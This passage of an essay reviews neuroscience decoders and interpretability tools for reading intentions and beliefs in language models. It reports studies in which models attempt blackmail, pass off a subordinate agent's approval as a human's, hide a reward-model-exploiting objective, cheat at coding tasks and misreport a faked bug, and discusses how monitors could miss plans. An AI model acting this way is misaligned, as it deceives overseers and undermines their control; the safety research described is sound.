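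### Knowing and being aware of a risk

Criminal law often treats people who know what they are doing as more culpable than people who are merely reckless. Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, looked for the difference between these two mental states in the brain. They told 40 people a story about carrying valuable items through a checkpoint. On each trial, people saw between one and five suitcases, one of which held the items, and decided whether to carry one chosen at random. They knew they would be carrying the items if there was one suitcase, but had only a 20% chance of carrying them if there were five.

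The proposition "my suitcase holds the items" effectively stays the same while the degree of belief changes, so this study comes close to decoding an attitude separately from its content. Half the volunteers learned the risk of being searched before they saw the suitcases, and half learned it afterwards. The researchers analysed brain activity from the moment the suitcases appeared, using only trials on which people agreed to carry one. Accuracy from guessing would be 50%.

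| One suitcase compared with | Search risk shown first | Search risk shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 55.3% | 32.2% |
| Three | 79.6% | 35.3% |
| Four | 75.7% | 34.2% |
| Five | 71% | 32.1% |

When people already knew the search risk, the classifier did well except in the comparison with two suitcases, which was not reliably above chance. That is the hardest case, because a 50% risk is the closest to certainty. When people didn't yet know the search risk, the classifier failed completely. (In fact it was wrong about two-thirds of the time, which isn't what guessing would produce and is hard to interpret with 20 people in the group.)

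A decoder for knowledge should have worked in both groups, because someone who sees a single suitcase knows what is in it whether or not they have heard about the guards. Vilares and colleagues suggest that people may wait until they have all the information before working out the risks. If so, the classifier detected knowledge only when people were using it to make a decision.

The pictures alone can't explain why the classifier worked in only one group. People saw more suitcases when they were uncertain, and visual areas did help to identify those trials, but both groups saw the same pictures. Removing the effects of the probability of being caught didn't change the results.

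They warn that the same brain pattern could appear in situations that have nothing to do with knowledge or recklessness. The classifier is informative only if the person is already known to be in one of those two states. That would not be known in advance when using a monitor to look for planners.

### The retracted study of suicidal thoughts

Just, Pan and colleagues (2017) reported in *Machine learning of neural representations of suicide and emotion concepts* that they could identify people with suicidal thoughts from how their brains responded to concepts. They compared 17 people with such thoughts to 17 without, and reported classifying 31 of the 34 correctly (91%), where guessing would give 50%. The most useful concepts included "death", "cruelty", "trouble", "carefree" and "good". Rea (2017) announced the study in *Brain Imaging Science Identifies Individuals With Suicidal Thoughts*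 and called the approach "innovative and promising".

The researchers retracted the paper in April 2023. They wrote in their notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023), that the method was flawed and overestimated the accuracy because they had tuned the classifier's features to that dataset. A feature here is a measurement the classifier uses, such as the activity in a group of voxels for the word "death".

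A classifier can look accurate by luck if its features were chosen using data from the people it is tested on, even if those people were left out of training. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with suicidal thoughts and is no better than a coin toss for each person. It will still put at least 24 of 34 people in the right group about 1.2% of the time, so researchers who tried 1,000 such features would find about 12 that did this well. A classifier built from those 12 would look excellent on the same 34 people but do no better than chance on new people.

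Critics objected to the small sample soon after publication, and Simon Eickhoff and colleagues published a formal critique in 2021. Timothy Verstynen, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon, was considering the paper as an example for a data science course when he noticed that information from the test data might have leaked into the model. Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania spent a month on the available code and couldn't reproduce the results. Verstynen and Kording submitted their critique in 2020, and two and a half years later the journal told them the paper would be retracted. Eickhoff told Retraction Watch that he would rather have kept the paper online beside the critiques.

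The retraction doesn't show that the idea is false, and the researchers said they would test it on new data. But even a sound result would have shown only which group a person belonged to. Someone who often thinks about suicide may respond unusually to the word "death" without thinking about suicide at that moment, and someone recently bereaved may respond unusually to it too. An unusual response to "pathogen" would be an equally poor guide to whether someone was planning to release one.

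### What carries over to artificial minds

Tests in new settings are as necessary for language models as for people. Uithol and colleagues changed only the scene, from breakfast to a supermarket, and their classifiers fell to chance. Researchers should therefore test a probe for intentions on new tasks and new wording, and fix its features before looking at the test data. They should also test it on the same content under another attitude, which most of these brain-decoding experiments did not do. Even a million runs of one network can show only how a probe performs on that network, not whether it would work on another.

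When a brain decoder fails, the information may still be in the brain, because an fMRI voxel averages the activity of many thousands of neurons and the blood takes seconds to respond. Artificial neural networks don't have this measurement problem, since researchers can read every activation exactly. If a probe for intentions fails in a new setting, either the network has no pattern for the intention common to both settings, or it has one in a form that the probe can't read.

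Researchers also can't repeat a human thought from exactly the same starting point. Dijkstra and Fleming got one useful answer from each person, because the question changed how people would look at the screen next time. With a network, they could restore the state from before the question and ask the question differently. Researchers also can't return one of Haynes's volunteers to the middle of the delay and offer £5 to subtract instead of add. They could make many such offers to copies of a network, each from the same starting point, and measure how easily its choice changed.

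## Whether active concepts carry a mark of belief, pretence or rejection

Researchers can list the concepts that are active in a language model at a given moment and check whether anything on the list indicates that the model believes, imagines, rejects or intends what it is representing. If Leslie's account of pretence applied to models, a decoder that found "pathogen", "city" and "release" in a model writing a novel should also find something that marks them as pretence, much as quotation marks set off words. If attitudes are more like boxes, where the same representation can be stored as a belief, a pretence or an intention, the list could be the same for a model writing a novel and a model planning a real release.

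*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that makes this easier to test. The Jacobian lens, developed at Anthropic, converts an activation into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to output, including many it never outputs.

### How the lens turns an activation into words

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A small change to the activation *h* at layer ℓ and token *t* spreads through the later layers and alters the final layer's activations at that token and the tokens after it. The Jacobian is a matrix describing this effect, in which each entry is the rate at which one number in a final activation changes as one number in *h* changes.

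Gurnee and colleagues computed these matrices for 1,000 samples of ordinary text. They averaged them over the samples, over the starting tokens *t* and over every later token *t*′ (including *t* itself), which gave one matrix per layer:

*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

To read a new activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the steps the model normally uses to turn its last activation into its next word:

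lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(ℓ) · *h*))

Here norm rescales the result, *W* converts it into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens are the readout.

In any single text, an activation can affect the output for reasons specific to that text. Averaging over many texts leaves roughly the outputs that would generally become more likely if the activation were slightly stronger.

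Words in the readout often affect the model's answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider", which is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". On 50 questions of this kind, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

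But the readout leaves out a lot. In the first third of the layers it is mostly noise, and in the last few it shows little more than the next word. In between, the words it finds account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, and some of what is missing affects the output. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An attitude could likewise guide a model without appearing in the readout, and Gurnee and colleagues accept that the lens might miss a well-practised bad habit.

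### Words without grammar

Gurnee and colleagues point out that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that these concepts are present but not how the model has bound them together. This is an even bigger problem for a word that might mark belief, pretence or rejection. A readout of "pathogen", "city", "release" and "fictional" could come from a novelist writing about a fictional release, a planner pretending to write a novel, or a defender who has noticed that someone else's novel is a cover story.

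Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one response, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long suggest that a model may have separate representations for a dog that does something and a dog that has something done to it, although the lens has only the word "dog" for both.

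An extension called the oracle lens recovers some of this structure. Gurnee and colleagues trained a second model to propose short phrases whose directions add up as closely as possible to an activation. They tried it on the blackmail test, in which an AI assistant learns of an executive's affair. At the end of one email, the ordinary lens could show only "black", the first token of "blackmail", while the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing". That phrase includes the act and the victim, but it could be part of a plan, a worry about what someone else will do, or a guess about where the story is going.

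### Imagining something, or trying not to

Some readouts include words for what the model is doing with a concept. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. As it copied, the lens showed "orange" and "lemon", but also "imagine", "thinking" and "imagery". In experiments like this, words for the mental act tended to appear in earlier layers than words for the content. The words for the mental act look like a mark of imagining, but they could just describe the task the researchers had set.

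Another experiment compared imagining something with taking it to be real. When the researchers showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens. They had also built a probe for Python from real examples and removed the part that the lens can read. Real Python code moved this probe much further than the instruction to imagine Python did, and the same was true of probes for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. The instruction to imagine left each probe within about one standard deviation of its usual value, while real examples moved it by three to six.

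A decoder that used both measurements could therefore have told imagined Python from real Python. This looks more like boxes than marks, since the concept was carried by different parts of the activation in the two cases. But the part that the lens reads isn't a box for pretence. When the researchers asked the model when the events in a passage took place, "past" appeared in the lens, and the model did take the events to be in the past. When they asked only for the next word, the model still used the past tense, but "past" didn't appear.

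The comparison also depends on the text containing something for the probe to detect. The planner, the novelist and the defender all represent a release that hasn't happened, so a probe for actual releases might not respond to any of them.

Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model to copy a sentence while thinking, or trying not to think, about one of 40 things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concept reached the top five words in nearly every trial under both instructions. In other tests, a concept appeared in the lens about as often when the model was forbidden to think about it as when the prompt just mentioned it, but much less often when the prompt called it irrelevant to the task. A monitor that watched for "pathogen" could therefore penalise a model for trying to obey an order not to think about pathogens.

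Other words did depend on the instruction. When the researchers told the model not to think of something, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. Neither word appeared when they told it to think of the same thing. In the base model, before it was trained as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the way people monitor their own errors. Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious, because they haven't shown that the failure, rather than the instruction, causes these words. The model failed in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare. Telling the model that the bridge is irrelevant works better, so it would provide some. If "damn" appeared only when the model still thought of the bridge, that would be good evidence that the model had noticed a failure. Even so, "damn" would be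 a reaction to thinking of the bridge, and it wouldn't show whether the model believed, imagined or rejected anything about it.

Models can need to represent a concept to avoid it. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked for a country that the sentence was *not* describing. When they removed the implied concept from the earlier layers in which the lens works, the model wrongly gave it as the answer about five times as often. The removal hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept when asked. So the model had to represent France to reject it, just as the sceptic has to represent an outbreak to deny that there will be one.

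### Whether "fictional" works like quotation marks

Role-play produced a better candidate for a mark of pretence. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 play 40 characters, including a cynic and a demon, and applied the lens at the token that opens the assistant's turn. "Fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly there. They didn't when the model was speaking as Claude, and they never did in the base model. The lens also produced these words in 12 conversations in which the assistant had drifted from its usual character. "Disclaimer" wasn't in any of these texts, so the model can't have been repeating it.

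A monitor could use this to recognise that a poisoner's monologue is a performance. But the researchers found these words at the start of the reply, where they would apply to all of it. A character's speech can mix claims the model believes with claims it doesn't, as when a fictional pharmacist gives a correct dose for an imaginary patient. Leslie's quotation marks, by contrast, go around one representation at a time, so a child can pretend that a cup is full while believing that it is red.

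If pretences carry marks, deleting the marks should make a mind treat a pretence as real. Gurnee and colleagues did something close to this with the blackmail test. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as well as "leverage" and "threat". Without intervention, the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. They then removed the directions for 28 tokens, including "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the others, it still refused on ethical grounds.

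Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests a simpler explanation in another of the commentaries. The intervention may just have stopped the model from writing words such as "test", and a model is more likely to act as if it isn't being tested when it hasn't written that it is. Nanda still expects some effect beyond this, because without the intervention the model didn't blackmail anyone even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

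Even a real effect wouldn't show that "fictional" is a mark. The model may have had an ordinary belief that the situation was made up, and lost it when the researchers removed the concept. Similarly, a child who forgot that it was a game might talk into the banana in earnest, even if no quotation marks had changed. Geach's observation about "true" also applies here, because "fictional" could appear in the readout while the model was still working out whether the situation was fictional.

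### "But" as a sign of rejection

Sonnet 4.5 has preferences on some questions that have no accepted answer, such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. Gurnee and colleagues wrote the start of the model's reply so that it chose the option the model disfavoured. Immediately after "Option A" or "Option B", the lens strongly showed "BUT". This signal was much weaker in the base model and when the reply chose the option the model preferred. The model didn't voice the objection. It went on to argue for the disfavoured option in 88% of cases and stopped in 11%.

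"BUT" is better evidence of an attitude than "damn" because the researchers had good comparisons. They also made the model begin with a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, or with an absurd preference attributed to someone else, such as a campaigner against high living costs who wanted higher food prices. In those cases the model almost always corrected itself or stopped, yet "BUT" was much weaker. Since "BUT" was strongest when the model was not about to contradict what it had just said, it can't simply be a preview of the next few words.

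The readout doesn't show what "BUT" applies to. The model may be rejecting the option, or it may have thought of an objection that it doesn't find convincing. It may also have noticed that the reply doesn't sound like something Claude would write. One way to find out would be to remove "BUT" and see whether the model argued for the option more wholeheartedly or chose it more often when the question came up again.

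Butlin and colleagues call the result striking, but they are interested in whether models have good or bad experiences, and they point out that merely thinking something is bad doesn't feel bad. Similarly, representing an objection is different from holding one. A fair-minded journalist summarising an opponent's case can think "but" throughout without rejecting the case.

### The same words in honest and dishonest models

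Words for deception show most clearly that an active concept can be about the situation. In one audit, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, and as the model read them the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". In another, Claude Opus 4.6 had a subordinate agent approve one of its own actions, then used the approval as if a human had given it. The lens again showed "fake" and "fraud", although this time the model was carrying out the deception. A monitor that raised an alarm at "fraud" would therefore also flag a model that had only spotted a deception.

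The lens can still be very good at revealing what a model is thinking about. Researchers trained one model to believe that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as preferring recipes with chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to hide this. When someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23, "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words before the model began to answer. These words appeared with all three kinds of question that Gurnee and colleagues tried, and never in a comparison model without the hidden objective.

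This would have given an auditor an excellent lead. But the two words identify the topic of the objective, not what the model intends to do about it. A model trained to find and report biased reward models might show the same words. Nanda was very impressed by this result, but warns that such narrow training can make a model think about its training topic all the time.

Another experiment suggests how much of the signal can come from what a model has read. A model's developers trained it first on documents describing ways to cheat at coding tasks, then on the tasks themselves, where it learned to cheat, and finally gave it safety training. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens after each stage as the model responded to ordinary coding requests. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were already prominent after training on the documents, before the model had practised cheating. Practice made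 them more prominent and safety training made them less so, which suggests that their prominence also partly followed the model's behaviour.

Nanda expects the lens to raise many false alarms and to be more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia reproduced several of the main results on a different model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but not those on poetry and arithmetic.

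For a functionalist, a word in the readout could still be part of an attitude if it had the right effects. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on principles such as honesty whenever someone interrupted it in the middle of a task, and it became more honest even when nobody interrupted it. In one test, an agent had faked a software bug and then had to report on its progress. On a scale from 0 (admitting the fake) to 1 (presenting it as real), the model's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in the lens readout, and removing them and related words raised the score to 0.22. The same removal made no difference to the original model, so the new words had much of the effect that a commitment to honesty would have.

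Nanda's group found something that resembles wondering. When Qwen read an ambiguous sentence, the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean". Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally explained the pun. When the researchers pushed its activations away from those tokens, it recommended boiled eggs for breakfast. If this preliminary result holds up, the tokens help start a search for an answer as well as marking the sentence as unclear.

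### Whether a model playing Darwin believes what it says

Researchers can use a truth probe, which scores how far a model takes a statement to be true, instead of looking for a word such as "fictional". Sturgeon and colleagues used such a probe to test whether models believe what they say in character.

Historical characters suit the test because people know roughly what they believed, and the model knows which of those beliefs turned out to be wrong. Sturgeon and colleagues used ten historical people and five typical figures from different eras, with 120 statements of each kind for each character. Sturgeon and colleagues give these examples for Darwin:

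| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The claims about the aether and the Sun are both false, so a model that has kept its modern beliefs should give both low scores, however well it plays Darwin. If playing Darwin changes its beliefs, the score for the aether claim should rise more than the score for the Sun claim.

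The researchers put models into character with an instruction, with examples, or by training them on 300 answers in the character's voice. They also used a more intensive method, Open Character Training, which trains a model on the character's outlook and on the model's own descriptions of itself in character. For comparison, they took models that had become broadly malicious after training on harmful medical advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect was fairly mild in the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, where 6% of answers to open-ended questions were malicious, up from none.

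To test the models' behaviour, the researchers had a model state a false claim, then replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Training | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 70% |
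| Harmful medical advice | 56% | 82% |

The truth scores are on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Training on 300 answers raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. Poor role-play doesn't explain the small rise, since the model gave the character's identity 98% of the time when asked about itself. When challenged about the aether, the model playing Darwin stayed in character, but said that it was no physicist and shouldn't have sounded so certain. The role did have some influence, as these models stood by a false claim only 0.5% of the time when their character would have rejected it.

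Training on harmful advice raised the scores by 0.28 for claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them. One of these models defended Pol Pot's emptying of Cambodia's cities and repeated itself when challenged. The training didn't make models defend claims in general, since Llama stood by only 35% of ordinary truths after it.

The results for Open Character Training are harder to interpret. The main reported rise of 0.12 comes from a layer where a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat-format text in the researchers' check. At a deeper layer, where the probe passed this check, scores for the character's false beliefs rose by 0.20 relative to other falsehoods. The model's rate of denying modern truths also rose by 37.5 percentage points. Intensive training therefore seems to have changed some of what the model represented internally as true,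 while ordinary role-play mostly changed what it said.

A truth score works more like Frege's sign for judgement than like Leslie's quotation marks. When the model plays Darwin, the claim about the aether lacks the high score of something the model takes to be true, but it doesn't gain a label. A truth score could show that a novelist doesn't believe the chapter, but it would do little to distinguish the novelist from the planner or the defender, because none of them believes the release has happened.

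### Belief or plausibility

All of this assumes that truth probes measure belief. The early probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested may have failed on negated statements because they had learned which words usually appear together. "Paris" and "the capital of France" appear together whether or not the sentence contains "not".

Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on a later set of statements, from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, and think the probes generalise well. In Llama, a true statement in chat format scored higher than a false one 92% of the time. But they accept that the probes may track how coherent a statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text. They use "belief" as shorthand for a combination of probe scores and behaviour, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance.

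They also trained a probe to separate the falsehoods that a character would have believed from those the character would have rejected. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's, which is evidence that the truth probe isn't simply detecting which statements suit the period. The truth probe could still be detecting general plausibility, because a claim can sound plausible without suiting any particular period.

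The role-play results are more helpful because they suggest that the probe wasn't measuring how likely a sentence was in the current conversation. If it had been, claims about the aether should have scored much higher once the model was speaking as Darwin, who is far more likely to make them, but their scores hardly rose. The probe read each statement in the user's part of the conversation, but moving the statements to the model's part didn't change the results significantly. The probe could still be measuring how plausible a sentence is in general, which playing Darwin wouldn't change.

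General plausibility could also explain the results from the models trained on harmful advice. Their training may have made statements excusing atrocities seem more normal without making the models believe them. The behavioural tests count against this, since a sentence that merely sounded normal shouldn't have much effect on later reasoning, and Llama reasoned from its false claims 82% of the time. But behaviour and probes don't always agree. On some topics, these models expressed malicious views strongly while the truth scores hardly moved. In role-play, behaviour and truth scores agreed only weakly. Models stood by about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those that scored one above.

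The challenge is also an imperfect test of belief. "Many experts disagree" adds pressure but very little evidence, and beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence. A firm believer in the aether might ask which experts disagree, while someone who had accepted it only for the sake of argument might drop it at once. Varying the evidence and the stakes, as Friedman and Duede propose, would improve the test. In some runs, researchers could describe an experiment that failed to detect the aether, and in others they could make something important depend on the answer.

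Sturgeon and colleagues describe several layers of believing what you say, including saying a claim, defending it, reasoning from it and representing it as true. A model can have some of these without the others, much like Schwitzgebel's borderline believers. This is a problem for using a truth probe as a lie detector. A model that contradicts itself across two conversations may be lying in one of them. But if taking on a character can change what the model represents as true, it may have been sincere in both, and a detector that assumed one fixed set of beliefs would wrongly label one of the statements a lie.

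## Whether a decoder can tell an intention from a plan merely considered

To write a good rhyming couplet, a poet usually has to choose the last word of the second line before writing the rest of the line, so couplets are a good place to look for intentions in a language model. Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The concepts "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

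When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time, and changed the rest of the line to fit. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

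*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for calling this planning. A model's representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word, and it must also cause the model to write a context that the word fits. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would have written "is" anyway, so it hasn't planned the sentence around "Austin". In the couplet, the representation of "rabbit" also helped to produce the word "like", which leads up to "rabbit".

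The stored word does part of what Bratman expects of an intention, because it leads the model to find means to an end. But the plan lasts only one line and the model has no rival goal, so the experiment can't show whether the plan rules out conflicting options. The researchers also replaced the word rather than giving the model a reason to drop it, so they didn't test whether the model would resist reconsidering its choice.

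A decoder that listed the concepts active at the line break would have found both "rabbit", which the model went on to use, and "habit", which it only considered. The researchers could tell which was which because they saw the rest of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found that the features for planned words seem to represent just the word, whether or not the model is planning to use it, so the features themselves don't appear to indicate intention.

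### Plans that a decoder can find but the model doesn't use

In Claude Haiku, changing the representation of "rabbit" affected the rhyme only when the researchers did it at the line break. The same representation works as a plan there but not elsewhere, so its position, rather than a separate marker, seems to make it a plan. If every model kept its plans in the same place, a decoder could look for them there.

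A probe can decode a coming rhyme from activations that the model doesn't use to produce it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict a poem's rhyme from activations at the line break, and the probes worked in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. It had almost no effect in the largest Qwen and Llama models, because they still relied on the last word of the first line.

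Planning also varies with model size. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 14B writes "an" because it is about to write "accountant", and Hanna and Ameisen made "an" less likely by removing the features for "accountant". Smaller models often failed at this. In couplets, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom planned the line around it. *What's the Plan?* reports that researchers can change the rhymes in many models by steering, or adding a direction to a model's activations. This result shows that a representation affects the rhyme, but not that the model built the line around it.

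### Decisions made before the reasoning

Choosing whether to use a tool is more like an ordinary decision than choosing a rhyme is, because the model picks one of two actions and often reasons about it first. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether two reasoning models would call a tool. Before the models wrote any reasoning, the probes scored above 0.9 on both sets of tasks, where guessing would score 0.5. These early predictions matched those made at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

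The researchers also computed the average difference in activations between runs that led to a tool call and runs that didn't. Steering with this difference reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the tasks, while steering with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. After steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

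The reasoning often rationalised the new decision in this way instead of arguing against it. The decision could still be an intention, even though intentions are supposed to be stable. If steering replaced one intention with another, we would expect the reasoning to support the new one. To test stability, researchers would have to leave the activations alone and give the model a reason to change its decision, such as news that the tool was slow.

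Other models seem to decide later. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that probes could predict the answers of ordinary instruction-tuned models before they reasoned, but did considerably worse on most datasets with the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B. Steering hardly changed that model's answers, even on the one dataset where the probe scored above 0.9. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe for a model's decision scored between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, about the same as the 0.63 from the text alone. At the end of the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976.

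What a monitor for intentions detects would therefore depend on when it reads the activations. If it reads them early, it may detect a leaning that the model will reconsider, or find nothing because the model hasn't decided. If it reads them late, it may only detect what the model has already written, as *Why2Speak* warns. Someone who writes "I could release it, or I could give up" may not have decided yet, in which case a decoder limited to "intends" or "doesn't intend" would be wrong either way.

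### Decoders that answer in sentences

The Jacobian lens produces words without grammar. A decoder that writes sentences can at least state an attitude, as in "the model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'". *LatentQA* builds such a decoder by training a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another, the natural language autoencoder, which was developed at Anthropic and doesn't need anyone to supply the right answers.

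A natural language autoencoder uses two further copies of the model that researchers want to study. The "verbalizer" receives an activation *h* and writes a short explanation *z*. The "reconstructor" sees only *z* and tries to produce the original activation:

*h* → *z* → *ĥ*

error = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

score = 1 − error / (error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 1 would be a perfect reconstruction. Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a small error, and trains the reconstructor to make better use of them. Scores rose from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8 during this training.

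The method works well enough to change what a model does. For the couplet about the carrot, the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote it to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as they expected. In another prompt, a user asked for an odd number but the system's instructions said even numbers would earn a reward. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steering with the difference made odd numbers more common.

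This second edit changed something like a belief about the reward, and the new wording didn't mention odd numbers. Researchers could test an attitude the same way, by changing "plans to end with 'rabbit'" to "considers 'rabbit' and rejects it". If the verb matters, the model should then avoid "rabbit", even though the word is still in the explanation.

### Why a good reconstruction doesn't prove the verb

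Suppose an activation mostly encodes a topic, and 1% of its variation depends on the model's attitude, meaning whether it intends or imagines what it is representing. If the explanation always gets the topic right and the verb wrong, and the reconstructor treats the verb as correct, the reconstruction will be off by twice the size of the attitude component. Squaring that gives four times the component's share, so the error will be 4% of the total variation. The score would be 0.96, which is higher than any that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report. An autoencoder could therefore score extremely well even if its explanations always confused imagining with intending.

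Training would push the verbalizer somewhat toward the right verb, but the reconstructor could also adapt to the wrong one. If the verbalizer wrote "intends" whenever the model was imagining something, the reconstructor could learn that "intends" stands for imagining. The two would then reconstruct the activation perfectly using a word that misleads every human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations and translating them into French, and the scores fell only slightly. That is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but the test wouldn't reveal a consistently wrong verb, because a good translation would preserve the mistake.

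The verbalizer may also have learned to write about thoughts and plans before it learned to read activations well. It was first trained on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" as it read a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

Explanations also contain invented details. One for the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about broad themes were true more often than specific ones, and that true claims were more likely to recur from one token to the next. Deleting a single true claim harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the differences were too noisy for this to reliably check any one claim.

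Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends trusting themes more than details, which is sensible but doesn't help much with attitudes. A planner, a novelist, a defender and a sceptic could all be thinking about the theme "an attack on a city", and whether one of them intends the attack is a detail. The researchers could check the decoder's claims only against the text the model had read, and the paper describes claims about a model's internal reasoning as "harder to verify".

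Sometimes the timing of a claim is more informative than its wording. In one test, a calculator tool gave 492 for a sum, and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. This is plausible, but the explanations could have missed an earlier plan. In the blackmail test, the model sometimes wrote that it was in a test, while the explanations for neighbouring tokens didn't mention it.

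### Finding a hidden motivation

The most relevant test of these autoencoders used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation. Like the model with the chocolate recipes in the previous section, it exploited supposed biases in reward models and concealed that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to find the one motivation behind its many odd habits without seeing the training data that produced them. According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

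This is a large improvement, though the auditor still failed in most attempts. The task is also a better test of finding knowledge than of finding an intention, because to win, the auditor had to show that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon. The autoencoder's explanations often described a habit as an example of "known reward model biases". Like the words the Jacobian lens found, this identifies the topic but not the aim, although the auditor could reasonably infer a motive by combining it with the model's behaviour.

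Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the autoencoder from copies of the model under investigation, so its weights already encoded what that model had learned about the biases. Some of its output could have come from those weights instead of the activation. This may not matter to an auditor looking for leads, but it matters more to someone who wants to show that the model had a particular aim at a particular moment.

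Anthropic also used the autoencoders to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The explanations showed signs of this in 16% of runs on a test of destructive actions in coding, although the model never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share.

These readings concern something like a belief, and the researchers had some ways to check them. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of testing moved the readings in the expected direction, and making the prompts more realistic tended to lower them. But a reading of 26% doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 26% of the time. The graders counted explanations such as "Consistent with swebench task format", and someone can recognise the style of an exam question without believing they are sitting an exam.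 Similar checks would be harder to run for intentions, because researchers know which conversations are tests but don't have a set of conversations in which they know what the model intends.

### Asking an oracle what a model wants

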